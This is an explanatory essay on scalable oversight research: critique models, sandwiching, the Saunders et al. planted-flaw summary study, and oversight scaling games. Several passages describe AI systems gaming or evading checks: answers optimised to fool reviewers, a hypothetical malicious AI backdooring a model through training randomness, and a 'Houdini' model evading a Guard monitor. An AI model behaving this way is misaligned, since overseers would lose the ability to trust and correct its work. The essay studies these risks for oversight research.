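# Does AI-assisted checking outpace AI generation? The evidence from critique models and sandwiching experiments

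## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Scalable oversight, a branch of AI alignment research, covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In most of these methods, one model does the work and another helps a person check it. Researchers who favour them argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and that help from AI makes checking easier still. Since 2022 they have supported this argument with two kinds of experiments. In critique experiments, a model describes the flaws in a summary or a piece of code, and a person uses that description to judge the work. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts grade the result. Sceptics mostly doubt that the results apply to work that nobody can test or check against a known answer.

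### Training from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text. Companies then turn it into a useful assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices so it can score new answers. The language model then writes many answers, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

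The reward model saves labour because people compare only a sample of the answers, and the model estimates how they would judge the rest. The sample can be quite small. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 50,000 comparisons, according to Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike adds that the training raised people's ratings of the answers as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have. He worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, which is one of the main statements of the case for assisted checking, in which a person judges an AI's output with the help of an AI system.

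Everything in RLHF rests on the people who compare the answers. Suppose that the score of an answer *a* splits into two parts:

$$s(a) = q(a) + e(a)$$

Here *q* is how good the answer really is and *e* is how much the raters overrate it. Training pushes *s* up, which can happen through a rise in either *q* or *e*. While raters judge well, *e* stays small and training mostly improves the answers. Once they judge badly, a model can earn the same reward by learning to sound right as by learning to be right.

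Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, plotted task difficulty against AI progress. The difficulty of the tasks that models can do rises as AI progresses, while the hardest task that a person can reliably evaluate stays at the same level. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. His example is a model that writes an entire codebase, which could have subtle bugs anywhere, and people already miss plenty of bugs in code that other people write. Scalable oversight is the attempt to raise the level of difficulty that people can evaluate by giving them AI help.

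### The claim that checking is easier

Leike thinks this can work because of a principle he calls "evaluation is easier than generation". In the codebase example, checking a program involves finding a suspicious line and then confirming that it is wrong. People are bad at finding such lines. If a model names the line and an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm the error, which is far less work. In these experiments, a critic is a model that takes a question and an answer and writes a description of the answer's flaws.

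Leike uses this to sort tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, so ordinary RLHF suffices. On level two, people need an assistant, but the assistant's own job (spotting bugs, say) is a level-one task, so people can train it by RLHF. On level three, the assistant's job is a level-two task, and each further level follows the same pattern. This technique is called recursive reward modeling. Leike does not expect it to scale indefinitely, but he wants it to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, and he thinks level two alone would help a lot. He acknowledges that at higher levels nobody can directly judge the assistant's work, so it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, and that a model may be better than its trainers at telling which level a task belongs to.

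Leike's evidence for the principle comes from many fields. In computer science, solutions to problems in the class NP can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers spend far less time judging staff than the staff spend working.

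His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take three hours each, or 12 in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions would agree on about 62% of them. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since they may share a blind spot. Leike claims only that reviewers can tell which papers get into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether those papers advance knowledge.

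Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to write a signature than to tell whether one is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise the dog in the encrypted result. Buyers of nutritional supplements have no laboratory to test them in, and Leike notes that poor products often flood that market. In most of his favourable cases, unlike that of supplements, the judge gets some feedback from the world, such as a scoreboard or a phone that works. He calls it an open question how much easier evaluation is without such feedback. If engineers suspect that a program contains a trojan, they cannot run it to see what happens, and rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding the trojan.

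Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, makes the broadest version of the claim. He says verification is much easier than generation in nearly every area of research and development. For example, a middling theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. Anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can find out whether it works. Christiano attaches conditions to some of these claims. Software is easier to verify than to write if the verifier can use it and also gets good tests and a clear explanation of how it works. Verifying a machine-learning paper may require independent replications or access to the code. In these cases the checker gets more than the bare answer.

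In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suspects that Christiano holds a stronger view, that verification is generally easy. Wentworth thinks this view is badly wrong. As evidence, he says that most of the goods in his own house have defects that a buyer would not know to look for. Defenders of Christiano reply that the claim is comparative, so a refrigerator with a hidden defect counts against it only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the defect.

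The defenders are right that the claim, as worded, is only comparative, but supervision requires more than checking being easier than generating. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check. A supervisor with ten hours cannot check it, even though checking is ten times faster than writing. Assisted checking is supposed to reduce the shortfall between the time a check takes and the time the supervisor has, and only experiments can show by how much.

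### A program that halts

Wentworth's first argument against the claim that verification is easier than generation comes from computability theory. He argues that people who find the claim obvious are usually thinking of problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Such problems therefore provide little evidence that verification is easier than generation in general.

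He then gives a problem where verification is harder than generation. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever, is trivial, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. But no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary program halts, as researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge explain in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They add that in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this impossibility to other properties of programs.

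A commenter replied that people who delegate work don't need to be able to verify every possible result, because they can reject whatever they can't verify. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely over six inches, the customer would need fine instruments to be sure, but can instead ask for a taller one. Similarly, if someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the right response is to send it back and ask for another.

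Computer science has a formal version of this reply. In the definition that lecturers at Stanford University teach, a verifier *V* for a set *L* receives an item *w* together with a certificate *c*, which is a piece of supporting evidence, and it must always finish:

$$w \in L \iff \text{there is some } c \text{ for which } V \text{ accepts } \langle w, c \rangle$$

If the verifier *V* accepts, the input *w* certainly belongs to the language *L*. If *V* rejects, either *w* does not belong or the certificate was bad, and the rejection does not show which. Halting fits this scheme. No checker can decide in general whether a program halts from the program alone, but if the programmer states how many steps it takes, the checker can run it for that many steps and see whether it halts.

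A drawback of the reply is that the checker will reject good work that arrives without a usable certificate. Leike accepts this. He imagines a model that writes code relying on its "intuition" that a certain number is prime. An assistant points out the missing evidence, and people discard the code even if the number is prime. Alignment researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning what people give up to use a system safely. A checker that rejects nearly everything is safe but nearly useless, so any test of checking has to count wrongful rejections as well as missed flaws.

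The reply also does not account for people accepting wrong answers, which a formal verifier never does. A commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguished outputs that leave the reviewer unsure from those where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The reviewer can reject the first kind or ask for an explanation, but this does not help with the second kind, which the commenter thought was rare with a good reviewer. Wentworth worries about an adversary that looks for such cases, choosing answers that will fool both the verification procedure and the person who relies on it.

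In the discussion of the halting example, the commenter who had proposed sending work back conceded that security flaws in code are very hard to find, but maintained that a correct claim about a flaw is easy to confirm once made. Wentworth answered that if there were flaws nobody could recognise even when told about them, nobody would have noticed those either, so the lack of known examples proves little. The commenter suggested looking in domains where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can show it by breaking in, whether or not anyone followed the reasoning. Experiments can therefore settle part of the disagreement, provided that the experimenters have some independent way to know the truth.

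### What an experiment needs

That proviso is hard to meet. Leike says a test task should come from real use, be hard enough that people need help with it, and have ground truth, meaning that the experimenters know the correct verdict independently of the people they are testing. The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because if people cannot judge a task, it is unclear where the correct verdict would come from.

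His solution is to have experimenters plant the flaw themselves. They take a real question and a real answer and put an error into a copy of the answer. They then show each participant either the original or the altered copy, never both, and give only some participants an assistant. Since the experimenters know what they planted, they can count how many participants find it.

Leike agreed with his audience that a planted flaw may look different from a natural flaw, one that a model or person makes without being asked to. An assistant might then detect the tampering without understanding what is wrong with the text. Sandwiching gets its ground truth from experts instead, which, as Leike observes, limits it to tasks where trustworthy experts exist.

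### Four findings that look alike

Suppose that researchers have solved this problem and hold 100 flawed answers from some model *m*. Write *P(m)* for the share of them that a person catches alone, *A(m)* for the share that the AI assistant catches alone, and *T(m)* for the share that the two catch as a team. Hold the rate of false alarms equal throughout, since otherwise a checker could score 100% by rejecting everything. People who say that AI-assisted checking "works" may then mean any of four things:

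1. Assisted people beat unassisted people: $T(m) > P(m)$.
2. Assisted people beat the model alone: $T(m) > A(m)$.
3. Checking keeps pace with generation as models improve: $T(m') \geq T(m)$, where *m′* is a more capable model and the assistant has improved along with it.
4. Checking holds when answers are optimised to pass it: $T(m^*) \approx T(m)$, where *m\** is the same model after training that rewards it for passing the check.

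(Sandwiching experiments usually count questions answered correctly instead of flaws caught, but the inequalities have the same form.)

The table uses invented numbers to show how far these can diverge. It lists how many flawed answers out of 100 are caught for an older model and for a newer one whose mistakes are subtler.

| Who checks | Older model's answers | Newer model's answers |
|---|---|---|
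| Person alone | 60 | 20 |
| Assistant alone | 70 | 45 |
| Person with assistant | 80 | 50 |

The uplift, which is how much better people check with assistance than without it, is 20 points on the older model and 30 on the newer. An experimenter who ran the study on both models would report that assistance helps and that its benefit is growing. People working with the assistant also beat the assistant alone both times. But they catch only half of the newer model's flawed answers, down from four in five of the older model's, so checking has fallen behind even though assistance helps more.

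We can establish whether checking outpaces generation in the strict sense only by comparing results across models. A study of a single model isn't enough, however large the uplift. Leike's argument also depends on this comparison, because he expects assisted people to keep an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators" as tasks get harder.

Better models also make fewer mistakes, which complicates the comparison. Suppose 40 of every 100 answers from the older model contain a flaw, against 10 of every 100 from the newer. At the catch rates in the table, the team misses eight flawed answers per hundred from the older model and five from the newer. Users are better off, but only because the newer model writes fewer flawed answers. A supervisor who needs to find the remaining flaws is in a worse position than before.

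Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, writes in a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, that people could still read and understand what models produced in 2025. He calls oversight beyond that point an unsolved problem. If he is right, experiments up to then tested checking where it should be easiest, and a flat or rising catch rate in them would be only modest evidence about how well checking works on output people can no longer understand.

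Checking can also fail under optimisation, even if the model's ability doesn't change. With the older model, the team catches 80 of every 100 flawed answers and misses 20. If the developer trains the model on the team's verdicts, flawed answers like the 20 it missed are rewarded, while those like the 80 it caught are not. If, after some rounds of training, 90 of every 100 flawed answers are of the kind the team misses, it will catch only about ten. A commenter on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* made this the main objection to handing alignment research to AI, arguing that selecting for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer.

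Leike concedes that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In his hypothetical example, a malicious AI system plants a backdoor in another model purely by controlling the randomness during training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong in the training code. Leike still thinks that evaluating such answers might be easier than generating them, and that an imperfect measure can be useful to optimise for a while.

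How reliable checking must be depends on the use. A company that wants help with routine code can accept a check that clever answers sometimes get past, if it catches enough ordinary mistakes. Alignment research needs a stronger check because its results would shape the next generation of AI systems, and Leike himself describes it as a path by which such systems could try to gain power over people. A single flaw of the wrong kind could do serious harm, so checking would have to keep pace with better models and also withstand answers optimised to get past it.

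## Critiques that help people find flaws in summaries

In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, which tested whether people check summaries better with AI help. The researchers trained a language model to criticise summaries and showed its critiques to people who were looking for flaws. Those people wrote about 50% more critiques than people working alone. The researchers also used summaries with planted flaws to find out whether the extra critiques were correct.

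### How the critic worked

The task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and writes up to a paragraph about one aspect of it. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, mostly news. OpenAI's hourly contractors, called labelers in the paper, wrote the questions.

One passage is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders. Near the end, the narrator thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." When asked about the story's setting, the model answered that it takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A person can confirm this by searching the story for the word "Minecraft", which is much less work than reading the whole story to see whether the answer left anything out.

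The model learned to write critiques by imitation. Labelers read summaries, mostly by earlier versions of the model, and wrote down what was wrong with them, and the researchers trained the model to predict what the labelers had written. The same model also learned to write summaries, so that the critic would know whatever the summariser knew. Finally, it learned to answer yes or no when shown a critique and asked whether it was valid and helpful. The researchers turned that answer into a helpfulness score:

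$$h = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

A score of 0.9 means the model predicts that a labeler will probably accept the critique. A trivial or wrong critique can therefore score high if people tend to accept critiques of that kind.

### Six labelers for each question

The researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, because they expected assistance to matter more on longer texts. For each question, they collected one answer from the model and two from a single labeler, one honest and one deliberately misleading. Each answer was tested with and without assistance, which made six conditions. A different labeler took each condition, and none of the six had seen the passage before.

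The researchers asked the labelers to write as many different critiques as they could, with no time limit, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed. For each critique, the labelers recorded how severe the flaw was, from minor to critical, and whether it concerned coverage (something missing), accuracy or coherence. They also rated the whole answer from 1 to 7 (perfect).

Assisted labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model. The researchers generated these at eight randomness settings, removed duplicates and listed the rest by helpfulness score, with the scores visible. Labelers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

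### More critiques, mostly of small things

Assistance increased the number of critiques for all three kinds of answer. Labelers found something to criticise in the model's own summaries 54% of the time without assistance and 78% of the time with it. The average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

Most of the critiques that assisted labelers submitted came from the model, and the labelers edited only 15.3% of those. They adopted about as many model critiques as unassisted labelers wrote from scratch. If the total rose by about half, assisted labelers wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted labelers did. The model had probably already listed some of the critiques they would otherwise have written, but some labelers may also have searched less hard once they had a list. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

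Assistance made little difference to how long people took, apart from about an extra minute with each additional critique. In an earlier trial, labelers without help averaged 6.3 minutes and 0.74 critiques. They averaged 5.8 minutes and 1.06 critiques with four model critiques, and 6.3 minutes and 1.31 critiques with eight.

Labelers found more inaccuracies and more major and critical flaws, but the largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions. Samples of the critic's work suggest that this was because it focused on small details. One summary mentioned that a woman had four children, and the model gave a helpfulness score of 0.95 to the complaint that the summary should have named them. For a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all five of the critic's distinct critiques were about the misspelling "principals", and two of them proposed adding a letter.

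It is debatable whether leaving out four children's names is a flaw in a one-paragraph summary. Christiano made a similar point about a critic's complaint that a summary of a sports tournament should mention the winners. He could see how this would help a reader, but noted that it was unclear how to trade length against detail. Saunders and colleagues accept that some of the critiques were nit-picky, and that it may be impossible to write an answer nobody can criticise when people's preferences differ.

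*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the study, describes the result as people finding "50% more flaws". But the labelers wrote 50% more critiques, which means they found 50% more flaws only if the extra critiques are as sound as the rest.

### Flaws planted on purpose

A labeler who reads eight confident criticisms may accept some that are wrong, and a wrong critique of a good summary adds as much to the count of flaws as a correct critique of a bad one. Someone who sees only the critiques can't tell the two apart, so the researchers had labelers write the misleading summaries.

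Writers were instructed to introduce severe errors that a reader would take a long time to notice, such as contradicting a detail buried in the passage or omitting an important point. They also recorded the flaw. For example, one honest summary stated that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police service and ministry staff. In the misleading version, the writer replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted labeler complained only that some responsibilities were missing. The assisted labeler adopted the model's critique that the ministry has no such role over judges.

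The writers then read other labelers' critiques of their misleading summaries. They recorded whether anyone had found the planted flaw and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Number of valid critiques | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

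This is the best evidence in the study, and Christiano considered it the cleanest evaluation. Assistance raised the catch rate by 18 points, and the share of valid critiques barely changed, so labelers were not just accepting whatever the model offered. The size of the effect is less certain. The error margins are one standard error each, so if the two figures are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The true increase could plausibly be from about 4 to about 32 points.

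Assisted labelers still missed 55% of the planted flaws. One misleading summary listed responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury but omitted that there were almost 50 in all, so the list seemed complete. The critic instead critiqued what the summary said about the customs division, and gave its own critique a helpfulness score of only 0.04. The assisted labeler adopted that critique, and both the assisted and unassisted labelers missed the omission.

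If the share of valid critiques stays the same while the total rises, the number of invalid ones rises too. The table's figures imply roughly 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without assistance and 0.39 with it. This increase matters in RLHF because an invalid critique can lower the score of a good answer.

It is unclear how often labelers would wrongly reject good summaries, because the writers checked whether criticisms were valid only on summaries that they had deliberately spoiled. Nobody checked in the same way whether labelers were right to criticise 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%. The honest human summaries can't be used to measure wrongful rejections either, because they contained natural flaws. For instance, the one about Azerbaijan credited the country's prosecutors with protecting ordinary citizens, which a labeler could not find in the article. The measurement would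 have required a set of summaries known to be good.

The planted flaws also varied a great deal in difficulty. The researchers published ten random examples from cases where each assisted labeler had used at least one model critique. In two of them, the "misleading" summary was just "No answer", though the passage plainly covered the topic, and the unassisted labelers noticed both times. When Leike presented the study in a 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether the graph implied that the planted flaws were less subtle than those in the model's summaries. Leike replied that the comparison was confounded because people sometimes plant flaws that are not hard to find. The 45% catch rate therefore depends on how hard the writers tried, and it doesn't measure the share of a model's own mistakes that an assisted person would catch.

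### Why a weak critic helped

When labelers judged critiques of answers with known flaws, they found the model's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT-style models but substantially less often than critiques written by people. Far stronger critics have followed, including the ones described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which were trained to find errors in code. The 2022 critic's own ability is therefore mainly of historical interest now, but it still matters how such a weak critic could help at all.

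The critiques helped partly because a critic doesn't have to be right every time. The labeler sees several critiques and can ignore the bad ones, losing only a little time. Leike's argument relies on this asymmetry, and here it worked with a model less capable than the people it assisted.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls the result "surprisingly strong" for a task that people don't find hard, and says it made him more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He also suggests that the result may be less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's labelers may not have been very careful or because models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws.

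Quite a lot of evidence suggests that labelers missed flaws through carelessness. Saunders and colleagues write that the task left little room for assistance to help, because people can evaluate these summaries in about ten minutes. Yet unassisted labelers found only 27% of the planted flaws. This would make sense if they were able to find the flaws but often didn't read closely enough, and the instruction to read only as much as necessary probably contributed. The researchers describe the critic, which had learned from the same pool of labelers, as a way to make those labelers more careful. They also thought it unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written.

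If this is right, the critic mostly pointed out flaws that raters could have found by reading more carefully. That is useful, because inattentive raters are a problem for RLHF, and people who supervise long or tedious work will always miss things. But people supervising a system more capable than themselves would also need help with flaws they would not find however carefully they read. The experiment provides little evidence about that kind of help, because the critic was trained to imitate the people it was helping.

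The two groups spent similar amounts of time, but Christiano found the control for time not very satisfying. Labelers decided for themselves when to stop, and nobody tested whether unassisted labelers would have found as many flaws as assisted ones if required to spend another five minutes on each passage.

Labelers could also settle any dispute by checking the text. In the misleading summary that Christiano used as an example in his commentary, Israeli soldiers came to take a girl's mother. The model's critique was that they took her father. One reader objected that he couldn't tell which was true, with or without the critique. Another replied that the people in the experiment presumably had the document, and Christiano edited his text to make this clear. The first reader had misunderstood the setup, but sceptics worry about people who really don't have the document, for whom the critique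 is just a second claim from a model.

### Finding flaws and judging answers

RLHF requires people to decide which of two answers is better, and finding flaws is only part of that. The OpenAI team first tried to help people with the comparison itself. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as ground truth and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within noise. Comparisons did get faster, but the team stopped because measuring the effect took so much labelling. They moved to flaw-finding partly because they expected it to be the easiest task for showing a benefit.

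This result appears only in an appendix, but it deserves more weight because it is the closest the study came to testing what RLHF requires. It is weak evidence against assistance, since noise could have hidden a small real benefit. The standard was also somewhat biased against the critic, because an assisted person would have been marked wrong for acting on a flaw that the critic pointed out and all five unassisted people missed.

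Christiano, who had previously worked with the team, thought the clearest test would be how much critiques improved the speed and accuracy of people's evaluations, as judged by others who had read the text carefully. He understood why the paper had no such result, given the small effects and the human time required. He thought the study was a promising sign and probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic domain. But he thought the help was slight, and did not think the study showed convincingly that the approach would work for alignment in practice. He expected much clearer success soon.

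Christiano was also somewhat persuaded by a test in which the model used critiques to rewrite its own summaries. Large models improved their summaries more when they received a good critique than when the researchers just asked for a better version. The rewritten summaries beat the originals about 60% of the time, which he thought was too small an advantage to rule out some other explanation. Saunders and colleagues had another reason for caution, because the results may have been even better when they generated eight rewrites without any critique and let the model pick the best.

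### What the researchers doubted themselves

The study has no ground truth apart from labelers' opinions, even in the planted-flaw check. Labelers wrote both the honest and the misleading summaries, judged the critiques, and supplied the critic's training data, and they made mistakes at each step. For example, the assisted labeler who saw the summary about the girl's mother marked the error as critical and then gave the summary a perfect 7. Saunders and colleagues expect labelers to become less reliable as tasks get harder, but they don't offer a way to measure ground truth once that happens.

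Labelers in the study agreed about 75% of the time, whether they were judging critiques or answers. This raises doubt about the principle behind the approach, that critiques are easier to judge than answers, because one would expect people to agree more often on the easier task. The result isn't decisive, since several critiques of one summary may be about equally good, and people ranking them will disagree even if each critique is simple to check. Still, the study doesn't show directly that judging critiques was easier.

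The paper lists as a limitation that evaluation is "not always easier than generation". Its example is the question of how to solve climate change. To judge an answer, people might need help with complex economic questions, and to judge the answers to those, they might need predictions about the effects of climate change. In that case, they face a question as hard as the first one, and recursive reward modeling has no easier task to build on.

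A critic can also recognise that an answer is bad but fail to explain what is wrong with it. The same paper compares these two abilities in the model. In the assistance experiment, the eight critiques shown to a labeler may therefore have left out problems that the model could in some sense detect.

Saunders and colleagues warned that positive results on easy tasks might not carry over to harder ones, where assistance would be most valuable. They proposed moving to code, mathematics, cryptic crosswords and questions about whole books, which are harder to evaluate but have more objective answers. Code was the natural next step because reviewers can often check a doubtful critique by running the program.

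## Whether critics improve as fast as the answers they check

The labeler experiment tested only one critic. To see whether critics keep up as models improve, Saunders and colleagues also trained models at five levels of capability and had each criticise its own summaries. The larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were still more successful at criticising their own work. Later researchers have made similar comparisons on other tasks and with stronger models, and their results depend a good deal on the task and on how much less capable the checker is than the model it checks.

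### The rate of undetected flaws

Let *f* be the share of a model's answers that contain a flaw, and *c* the share of those flawed answers for which the critic gives a valid critique. The rate of undetected flaws is then

$$U = f\,(1 - c)$$

As models improve, *f* usually falls, but *c* can move either way. If the new values are *f′* and *c′*, undetected flaws become rarer exactly when

$$\frac{1 - c'}{1 - c} < \frac{f}{f'}$$

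Suppose 40% of an older model's answers are flawed and the critic catches 70% of those, leaving undetected flaws in 12% of all answers. Now suppose only 20% of a newer model's answers are flawed. The rate of undetected flaws falls to 10% if the critic catches half of the flawed answers, but rises to 14% if it catches 30%.

This arithmetic is reassuring only for unintentional mistakes. A model that is trying to get a flaw past its checker may insert more working flaws as it becomes more capable, in which case *f* rises instead of falling.

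### Larger models criticising their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can find flaws in its own answers that it failed to avoid, because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. They tested this by measuring how often a model wrote a helpful critique of its own flawed summaries.

The five pre-trained models differed in more than size, so the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted held-out text written by the labelers. Labelers could find something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and in less than 70% of the strongest models'. A drop that large in *f* would have kept the rate of undetected flaws level even if *c* had fallen from, say, 50% to 39%.

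*c* appears to have risen. The larger the model, the more often labelers judged its critiques of its own summaries helpful. This held both for all summaries and for only those in which a labeler had independently found a flaw. The researchers also paired critics of each size with summaries from models of each size. Larger critics did better on the same summaries, and any given critic did worse on summaries from larger models. When critic and summariser grew together, the critic's improvement outweighed the added difficulty of critiquing a larger model's summaries.

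This is the most direct evidence from 2022 that checking can outpace generation, but the measurement overstates the critic's ability. A critique can count as helpful without addressing the most important flaw. If a summary contains a false claim and a misspelling, for example, pointing out the misspelling is enough. The measurement also covers only flaws that labelers could see. Unassisted labelers missed most of the flaws in the planted-flaw experiment, so they probably missed many natural flaws too. If labelers are more likely to miss larger models' flaws, *f* will be too low for those models, and *c* will be based on the flaws that are easy to find.

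Saunders and colleagues note that their training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which may have helped the larger critics, though they think this effect was minor. The trend was also less consistent on artificial tasks with known correct answers. The researchers had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold if both the summariser and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. This question is important because most assistants now go through such training.

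### Recognising a bad answer without explaining it

When a critic misses a flaw, the model may have no sign that anything is wrong. Alternatively, it may be able to tell that the answer is bad but fail to say why. The difference matters because better training might get a model to report a flaw it can already detect. Saunders and colleagues tried to separate these cases by comparing three abilities, each measured by how good an answer the model ends up with:

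- **Generating (G):** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating (D):** the model writes *N* answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one it rates safest.
- **Critiquing (C):** the model writes *N* answers and a critique of each. A person judges how severe each valid critique is, and the answer with the mildest problem is kept.

The method is called best-of-*N* selection, and the main results use *N* = 2. Because the model only compares answers to the same question, it can't score well just by identifying which questions are hard.

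The researchers then asked how often the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. A useless selector wins half the time. A perfect one can't win every time, because the ordinary answer is itself one of the *N* candidates. With probability 1/*N* the selector picks that very answer, which counts as half a win. At best it wins all the other comparisons:

$$\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

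For *N* = 2 the ceiling is 75%, so all the results have to fit between 50% and 75%. The range is narrower still on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, because both candidates may be right or both wrong. If a model is right with probability *a* and its two answers are independent, a perfect selector's win rate is

$$\frac{1 + a(1-a)}{2}$$

This is at most 62.5% and approaches 50% as the model becomes perfect. A gap between abilities can therefore shrink with scale because the task has become easy, even if the model is no better at explaining its mistakes.

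Saunders and colleagues ran the test on summaries and on artificial tasks where a program could check both the answers and the critiques. In one of these tasks, 3-SAT, the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. RACE is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Task | What a valid critique points out | D minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw that a labeler accepts | Positive |
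| 3-SAT | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Negative |
| RACE | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

Models were better at discriminating and critiquing than at generating, except where a model could not do the task at all. This supports the claim that checking is easier than producing, at least on these tasks. Less encouragingly, discriminating beat critiquing on summaries by about the same margin at every model size. That margin may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE.

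A positive gap means that the model can tell that an answer is bad without giving a reason that a person accepts. Sometimes the model may not have found a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to be flawed. That guess would help it select answers but give a reviewer nothing to check. The gap for summaries is therefore an upper estimate of how many flaws the model detected but did not explain.

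Negative gaps also need careful interpretation, because the critic gets help that the discriminator doesn't. A person or program checks each critique, so the model can flag a digit as wrong without being confident and lose nothing if the checker rejects the critique. The researchers regard this as a real benefit of keeping a person involved, but they expect the effect to be small for very capable models, which should be able to predict whether a person will accept a critique.

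The researchers also tried to strengthen the critic by showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one. This improved people's selections, but they still seemed to fall short of the model's own discrimination. Another test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from the labeler experiment, for which the researchers knew the right choice. The model picked the honest summary more often when it directly estimated whether each summary contained a flaw than when it relied on its most convincing critique. Generating more critiques helped, but accuracy appeared to level off below that of the direct estimate.

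These gaps matter for training. If a model can write good answers but can't explain what is wrong with certain worse ones, people who rely on its critiques will reward both, so training will not discourage the worse answers. The researchers warn that a model trained this way could learn to produce answers that look good but aren't. Closing the gap between discriminating and critiquing would be a stronger safeguard, because people would then hear about every flaw the model could detect.

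A critic can, however, find flaws that the discriminator misses. If code contained a common security hole that no programmer had yet noticed, labelers would mark the code as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole if it could predict that people would recognise the problem once they saw it. Critics can therefore help most where people's unaided judgments are wrong, if those people can confirm the critique.

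### Overseers rated like chess players

In the 2022 comparison, when the critic and the model it criticised grew together, the critic was always as capable as the model. This is not the case when people or weaker models supervise a more capable system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the checker is less capable than the system it checks.

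They set up games between two models. The Guard tries to catch the other player, called Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model played both roles against the other models and received a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's expected win rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

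A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten times for each loss. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability *g*, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as *g* increased, and level off once the model could play no better. Ratings in a simple counting game showed all three phases.

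On the rising part of the line, let *m*<sub>G</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub> be the slopes for Guard and Houdini, and *b*<sub>G</sub> and *b*<sub>H</sub> their starting levels. If the Guard is Δ points less capable in general than Houdini, its lead in the game is

$$E_G - E_H = (b_G - b_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_G\,\Delta$$

With Δ = 0, the two players are equally capable, and checking outpaces evasion as models improve if *m*<sub>G</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>H</sub>. The last term is how much the Guard loses by lagging behind. A steep slope for the Guard helps if overseers improve along with the systems they oversee, but it also means that the Guard loses more for each point of lag.

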